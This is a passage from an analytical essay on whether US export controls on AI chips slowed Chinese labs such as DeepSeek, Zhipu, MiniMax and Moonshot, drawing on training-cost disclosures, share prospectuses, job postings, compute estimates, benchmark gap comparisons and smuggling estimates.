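DeepSeek supplied the numbers eight months later, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal Nature. It had trained R1 on 512 H800s, a quarter of the number in V3's cluster. The paper's supplementary material divides the work into three parts, again at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour:

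| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours are consistent with the number of chips. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80, which comes to 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. The total cost is about 5% of V3's and less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for the step from V3 to R1. Like the figure for V3, it excludes failed attempts and earlier research. It also excludes the cost of training V3, which R1 was built on. Together, V3 and R1 took about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million at the same price per hour.

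DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

These figures weaken the suspicion that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1 to hide a huge amount of computing. Nature's reviewers could ask for more detail and check whether the account made sense, but they didn't inspect the data centre. The paper's account of which type of chip was used is still DeepSeek's own statement, and admitting to H100s when it was published would have caused the company serious trouble.

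### Share prospectuses

Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the companies with empty cells in the table, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Public companies must disclose their spending and can face penalties for misleading investors, so their filings are a more reliable source on spending than launch events or social media posts.

MiniMax and Zhipu both mainly rented their chips. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax used only cloud services for its research and development. Its annual operating expenses grew from $14.4 million in 2022 to $290.4 million in 2024, mainly because it was spending more on cloud services for training. Zhipu owned and leased some equipment but seems to have relied mostly on outside providers.

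The amounts give a rough idea of how many chips each company used. Denain and Wu consider $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour a plausible price. Dividing the spending by the price, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of chips the company could have rented without interruption:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Chips rented all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 5,400 to 10,700 |
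| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 8,200 to 16,400 |

Zhipu's number is a minimum because the spending excludes chips it owned. Both companies could have afforded several clusters the size of DeepSeek's. But MiniMax spent some of its money on video models rather than language models. Denain and Wu estimate that one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of its spending on final training runs in 2025.

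To convert training compute into dollars, Denain and Wu had to assume that both companies used H800s, so the spending figures do not show which type of chip either company used. The assumption fits MiniMax's later technical paper, which reports using 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its June 2025 model, M1. There is no similar confirmation for Zhipu. The periods in the table also start after the release of GLM-4 and abab 6.5, so the figures are only indirect evidence for those two models.

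The United States blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025 over alleged work with the Chinese military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. This restricted the company's access to American technology, but it came a year after GLM-4 and cannot have affected that model.

### Job advertisements and Chinese chips

Job postings also offer clues, since companies have to tell engineers which hardware they will work with. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) treats ByteDance's mention of several other chip lines as clear evidence that it was looking beyond Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot was looking for someone to procure cloud computing, which fits a wider pattern of start-ups renting from Chinese providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

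Job advertisements describe what a company wants to do next, so they are poor evidence of how it trained earlier models, but they can show how far new hardware has come. Zhipu wrote in one job posting that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator from early 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-Image has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest models.

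Epoch AI concludes that Chinese labs often use Chinese chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. If that was still true in 2026, Chinese chips are very unlikely to have trained many of the eight models from 2023 and 2024 whose hardware cells are empty. Nvidia chips probably trained most or all of them, and the main uncertainty is which Nvidia chips each company used and how it got them.

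## What the timing shows about whether the controls worked

The export controls did not stop Chinese companies from training GPT-4-class models. Baidu said it had one in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, and by the end of 2024 Tencent and DeepSeek had models that scored slightly above the original GPT-4 on MMLU. If the controls were meant to prevent such models, they failed. Most people who argue about them have a different aim in mind:

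- Delay: Chinese labs reach a given level later than they would have without the controls.
- Limits on scale and use: Chinese labs can train good models, but they run fewer experiments, train smaller models or serve fewer users.
- An American lead: the best American models stay ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) describes the purpose of the controls as impeding China's progress in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, describes it as keeping democracies ahead (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025). BIS justified its 2023 rule with military uses such as missile guidance, which is consistent with either aim. The same fact can count against one aim and in favour of another. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was large enough to train V3, so the controls did not prevent the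 model, but they may be the reason the cluster wasn't larger.

### From purchase to release

A lab needs time to turn chips into a model because it has to install and connect them, test designs in small runs, carry out the final training run and prepare the model for release. The final run is often the shortest part, and DeepSeek-V3's took 57 days. High-Flyer built its A100 cluster in 2021, two years before it founded DeepSeek and before the first DeepSeek models came out.

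According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before legal sales ended on 23 October 2023, so sales must have begun around the end of March.

| DeepSeek model trained on H800s | Released | Months after H800 sales began | Months after they ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67-billion-parameter model | November 2023 | about 8 | about 1 |
| V2 | May 2024 | about 14 | about 7 |
| V3 | December 2024 | about 21 | about 14 |
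| R1 | January 2025 | about 22 | about 15 |

DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the October 2023 rule, but that rule did not affect chips that Chinese companies already owned. Even perfect enforcement from the first day would have left DeepSeek with the same H800s. V3 and R1 therefore provide evidence about the 2022 rule, which let Nvidia sell the H800, but very little evidence about the 2023 rule that replaced it.

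The table also shows that a gap in the rules can matter long after it closes. The H800 was on sale for only seven months, but labs were still using it to train the best Chinese models nearly two years after it came out. MiniMax used H800s to train its M1 model in 2025.

Judging by what Chinese executives said in November 2023, 01.AI's chip supply would have lasted until about May 2025, and Baidu's until some time between November 2024 and November 2025. The second rule should therefore have begun to cause shortages around then, with effects visible in the models of 2025 and clearer in those of 2026. The effects should appear first in the largest models, since a fixed stock of chips is still enough to train GPT-4-class ones.

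### Did software overcome the controls?

Gupta and colleagues argued in November 2024 that hardware restrictions no longer hold back AI, because better software makes weaker chips good enough. They cite mixture-of-experts models, 16-bit arithmetic and software that splits a model across many chips with little idle time. American universities, which can't get the best chips either, rely on the same methods. Gupta and colleagues also expect Nvidia to keep designing chips just below any threshold, as it did with the RTX 4090D, a gaming card made to comply with the 2023 rule. Instead of stricter limits, they propose that the US government train models on restricted hardware to learn what Chinese labs could do with it.

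Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose the controls leave a lab with a tenth of the computing power that a certain model requires. If better methods reduce the requirement threefold every year, as Epoch AI estimates, the lab can train the model after t years, where

3ᵗ = 10, so t ≈ 2.1.

Cutting a lab's computing power by 90% delays a model of a given quality by about two years, and cutting it by 75% delays it by 15 months. A limit on chips can't permanently keep a country from building GPT-4-class models unless it is continually tightened.

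The argument is much weaker when applied to the aim of keeping an American lead, because American labs can also use nearly all the methods in the paper. Training with the 16-bit format that Tencent used can be up to 2.5 times as fast as with 32-bit numbers on an A100, but Google developed the format and it is standard everywhere. If a new method makes every chip three times as productive, a lab with ten times as many chips as a rival still has ten times the effective computing power.

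The paper's main example, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, is also weak evidence. Tencent probably trained it on H800s, not on H20s as Gupta and colleagues concluded. That would make the model another product of the months when the H800 was legal.

### Does the effect come later?

In a study for CSIS, Gregory Allen argues the opposite. He attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the "lagging impact" of a flawed first rule and expects the controls to matter most in the next rounds of growth, when leading labs use ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much computing power. RAND likewise responded to DeepSeek in February 2025 by calling for smarter export controls, not their removal.

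Amodei's version is the easiest to test because it includes numbers and dates. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the controls were never meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that China could hide $1 billion of trade, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He also read DeepSeek's reported mix of H800s, H20s and H100s as a sign that the controls were working, since a lab that could buy freely would have bought only H100s.

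Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier, so his essay is not neutral. But his argument about dates doesn't depend on his motives, and the table above supports it.

But he also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, and guessed that its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major ones had. If he was right, two years of controls had not limited DeepSeek's scale very much. The gap was probably larger than he guessed. DeepSeek's chips had the combined speed of perhaps 24,500 H100s. The Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI had about eight times that capacity, having grown to 200,000 H100s by early 2025, according to CSIS.

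A more basic objection to the claim that the effect comes later is that its defenders can repeat it after every strong Chinese model, each time blaming the last loophole. The controls' record includes their loopholes and the year it took to close the one for the A800 and H800. The claim is useful only if it includes a prediction with a date, and Amodei's window was about half over by December 2026.

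### Did scarcity make Chinese labs efficient?

Some critics think the controls have backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, called China's efficiency gains "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". Brookings argued in January 2025 that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with too few chips were learning to do more with them.

Scarcity evidently influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. The lab gave up tensor parallelism in training because of the H800's slow links. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Yu in July 2024 that the lab studied new model designs "to realize stronger model capability with limited resources".

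DeepSeek might have worked just as hard on efficiency with more chips. High-Flyer was already using cheap hardware and its own software in 2021, when it could have bought anything Nvidia sold. Other Chinese labs faced the same restrictions as DeepSeek, but according to Yu most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama models, which suggests that scarcity alone wasn't enough to produce new designs.

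American labs, which faced no chip ban, were also becoming more efficient at the time. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. His example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all tests, at about a tenth of the price to users. He thinks V3 fits this trend, with performance close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older.

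Outsiders can't check Anthropic's training costs, but they can compare V3 with GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months, or 1.75 years, after GPT-4. If the compute needed for GPT-4's level fell threefold a year, by then it would have been

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3¹·⁷⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, close to what the trend predicts from GPT-4's training compute. The estimate for GPT-4 is too rough to support so close a match, and V3 was a somewhat better model, so DeepSeek may have been slightly ahead of the trend. But there is no sign of an efficiency gain so large that the export controls are needed to explain it.

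CSIS adds that the efficiency argument leaves out what Chinese labs would have achieved with more chips. Nobody knows how much that would have been, but an efficient lab gains more from each additional chip, so DeepSeek's skill suggests that the controls held China back more than they would have if its labs were less efficient.

The same argument is harder to dismiss for chip makers. A model developer always has a reason to save computing power, but a Chinese company had much less reason to buy Huawei's chips while it could freely buy Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese firms to invest in research and build their own technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long opposed the bans, partly because he thinks American influence depends on other countries using American chips.

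So far, this effect has been limited. IFP reports that Huawei got part of its supply from abroad in breach of the controls, buying more than two million chip dies (bare pieces of silicon) through shell companies. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors in summer 2026, in which he said that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. He was cautiously optimistic about training on them, and the investors asked more about this than about anything else.

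### What the shortage cost

In the July 2024 interview, Liang told Yu that he had no short-term plans to raise money. He said money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

This is the best-known statement by a Chinese lab about the controls, and there is good reason to believe it. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so Liang had no need to impress investors, and he was speaking nine months after sales of the H800 ended, when he would have been feeling the effects. But he was talking about DeepSeek. When discussing why Chinese companies in general innovate so little, he blamed a lack of confidence and of experience in organising talented people, and did not mention chips.

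A second remark from the interview has caused some confusion. CSIS writes that, according to Liang, US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and explains this as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. In Yu's interview, the figures are about something else. Liang estimated that China's best labs were behind the best international level in two ways:

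- Their model designs and training methods needed about twice as much computing power for the same result.
- They also used data less efficiently, which might double the requirement again.

Multiplying the two gaps, each a factor of two, gives the factor of four. Liang did not mention the H800 or the export controls in this answer, and he said DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps. CSIS doesn't name the interview it used, so Liang may have said something different elsewhere, but the numbers are the same, so it seems more likely that CSIS misread this answer.

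A penalty of that size is also inconsistent with the utilisation figures. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model reached about 38% utilisation on H800s. To be twice as fast in practice, H100s would have had to reach 76%, far above ByteDance's very high 55%. Being four times as fast would have required 152%, which is impossible.

The remark is evidence against the idea that scarcity had made Chinese labs unusually efficient. Almost two years after the first controls, the head of DeepSeek, the most efficient of them, thought that China's best labs needed up to four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same results. V3, released five months later, suggests that DeepSeek then caught up quickly.

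The October 2023 rule made legal chips more than two and a half times as expensive for the same training speed. An A800 cost about $10,000 in 2023 and had 0.32 times the speed of an H100, which comes to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20s, which had the combined training speed of 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. A smuggled H100 cost around $50,000, including its share of the server, which was less than the same speed in H20s. This helps explain why smuggling grew. The comparison applies to training, not inference.

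A chip shortage may also have affected DeepSeek's service to users. When its app became popular in January 2025, the service often failed and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it had too few chips. That is plausible, although by March the company needed only about 2,200 H800s at peak times, far fewer than SemiAnalysis believed it had. DeepSeek may have had enough chips in total but not wanted to take more of them away from research.

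### Training compute since GPT-4

If the shortage limited the scale of Chinese models, training compute should show it most directly. Epoch AI has published estimates for some of the leading models, though it calls those for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
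| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.20 |
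| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.28 |

None of these Chinese models took as much computing to train as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. DeepSeek's total rose by only about a quarter between December 2024 and December 2025. If it had grown 4.6-fold, the general rate Epoch AI estimates, V3.2 would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table's American models from the summer of 2025 took 4 to 100 times as much computing as the Chinese ones, depending on the pair compared.

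As predicted, Chinese training runs stopped growing at about the time when labs' 2023 chip stocks should have become too small. But a chip shortage isn't the only possible explanation, because labs everywhere were moving computing power from the final training run to reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users. GPT-5 came more than two years after GPT-4 and took only about three times as much compute, although OpenAI could buy the best chips on the market. The table is good evidence that Chinese training runs were smaller, but weaker evidence that the controls were the reason.

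Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3 (July 2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters, over four times as many as V3. So at least one Chinese lab could build and serve a much larger model almost three years after the October 2023 rule, though the parameter count alone isn't enough to determine its training compute.

### The capability gap

How far Chinese models are behind American ones depends heavily on how the gap is measured. Most comparisons take a model's score and count the time since an American or proprietary model first reached it. Many compare "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. This only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States, though most of the best open-weight models have been Chinese.

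*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis keeps on one scale over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) used the same company's better-known Intelligence Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared the Intelligence Index with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so models don't all have to take the same tests, and hard tests reveal more about strong models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which were private, meaning developers couldn't see their questions in advance.

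| Comparison | Scale | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| | | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months |
| | | Best open models, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| scaling01 | Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
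| | ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open models, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| | Private benchmarks | Open models, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The comparisons also show different trends. By yaroslavvb's count, the gap shrank from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to about three, but *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025. Much of this difference comes from the starting point. A trend that starts with R1 looks much worse for China than one that starts with V3, though the two models came out only a month apart. V3 was a conventional model at a time when OpenAI already had one trained to reason, while R1 was one of the first reasoning models from anyone else. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which several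 companies could briefly produce similar results because the new method was still cheap. SemiAnalysis divides the period into eras with different benchmarks instead of using a single trend.

Kimi K3 led many people to lower their estimates of America's AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was 6 to 12 months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, now thought it was closer to "a matter of weeks". Interconnects put it at perhaps three to five months.

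The more cautious figure is more convincing. K3 did best on tests of web design and short programming tasks, which are useful but easy for a developer to train for. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old OpenAI model, according to scaling01. The large gap between scores on public and private benchmarks also supports the cautious figure, although it doesn't show that only Chinese labs tune their models to public tests.

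Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot made it available online on 23 October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and the model was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and one of Google's Gemini 4 models at 53. On the Progress Index, it matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. Raschka's 64-day gap runs to 4 November, when Moonshot published the parameters, but the gap was 52 days to 23 October, when people could first use the model.

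By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime. K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap on a single day can therefore be misleading by a month or more in either direction.

In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match today's best American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, around 23 December, eight and a half months after that model's limited release in April. That date now looks slightly too late. Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on the ECI, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index in October. The two indexes differ, so this isn't a strict test of the forecast.

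All these comparisons measure time from public releases. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and the best American labs have probably held back other models for longer. Moonshot may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs were holding back their most capable models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty about the models' hacking and biology capabilities. If so, the true gap was larger than the public one.

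### How the predictions have held up

Computing power and capability can be put on the same scale. If computing power grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective computing power grows 4.6 × 3 = 13.8-fold. A lab that has k times less computing power than its competitor, but keeps up with both rates of growth, falls behind by

lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(13.8).

| Disadvantage in computing power (k) | Expected lag |
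|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 10 to 11 months |
| 100-fold | 21 months |

A measured gap of four months corresponds to a disadvantage of about 2.4-fold, while estimates based on 2025 training compute range from 4-fold to 100-fold. Chinese training runs also weren't growing at the assumed rate, so the gap should have been widening, but on most public measures it stayed the same or shrank.

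Chinese labs have therefore done better than their computing power would suggest. One likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. CSIS sees quite strong evidence that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek's early models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. According to scaling01, Anthropic has also traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, though nobody outside the labs knows how much they helped. Following is also easier than leading, because a lab that comes second already knows which ideas work. Chip controls don't prevent labs from distilling stronger models or learning from what others have already tried.

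The prediction of a delayed effect was partly right. Chinese training runs fell far behind American ones in size after the chips stockpiled in 2023 had aged. But the predicted large American lead in capability had not appeared in public models by December 2026. The strongest evidence for it is the gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which had been smaller at the time of R1. Amodei's prediction covers the period to the end of 2027, so the lead may still come, and the best unreleased American models could already have it.

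In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and no export rule limits what it can buy at home. Differences in skill and priorities between labs can evidently matter as much as any effect of the controls on the gap between countries. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told his investors that America would keep its advantage in capability for now.

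### Why the test is impure

A clean test of the controls would compare Chinese labs that couldn't get advanced American chips after October 2023 with the same labs under free trade. Neither situation existed, because the controls restricted trade but Chinese companies kept getting such chips, legally and illegally.

Smuggling was the largest known way that chips got past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, more than Amodei thought smugglers could manage. Even at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, half the typical resale price, these chips would have been worth more than $16 billion. Amodei was right that trade on this scale is hard to hide completely. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered several large cases, but most of the chips had reached their buyers by then.

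Without those chips, China would have had a third less computing power, which by the formula above would have added only about two months to its lag. This estimate is crude because it assumes that every lab would have lost the same share, while labs that depended on smuggled chips would have lost a far larger share than Tencent or Alibaba.

DeepSeek may be one of the buyers. In the leaked minutes, Liang said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, this is a rare admission by the head of a leading Chinese lab. The remark doesn't indicate how many chips he meant. It is also weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, which it had released long before the meeting.

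Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and there is no comparable estimate of their number. Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan alone are about as fast as 34,000 H100s, which is more computing power than DeepSeek's entire fleet has in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Counting only chips inside China therefore understates the computing power of companies that could afford such leases.

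The United States also allowed some sales, first of the H20 and later, under licence, of the much faster H200. IBTimes UK reports that an outside laboratory had to test the H200s before shipment and that China could receive no more than half as many as American customers bought. Very few H200s had arrived by the time Moonshot released K3, so they can't explain that model. But because the policy allowed these sales, 2026 is a poor test of what strict controls would do.

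Chinese government policy caused some of the chip shortage of 2025 and 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the government told companies to buy domestic chips and instructed customs officers to stop H200s at the border, although many companies still wanted Nvidia's. Attributing the whole shortage to American export controls would therefore overstate their effect. An estimate of what effective controls could achieve will also be too low if it ignores smuggled and rented chips.

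The November 2026 rule on remote access could test the controls faster than earlier rules did, because it can cut labs off from chips they already use. If rented chips have mattered as much as some of the leases suggest, and if BIS refuses most licence applications, the effect should be visible in Chinese models within months of the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres.
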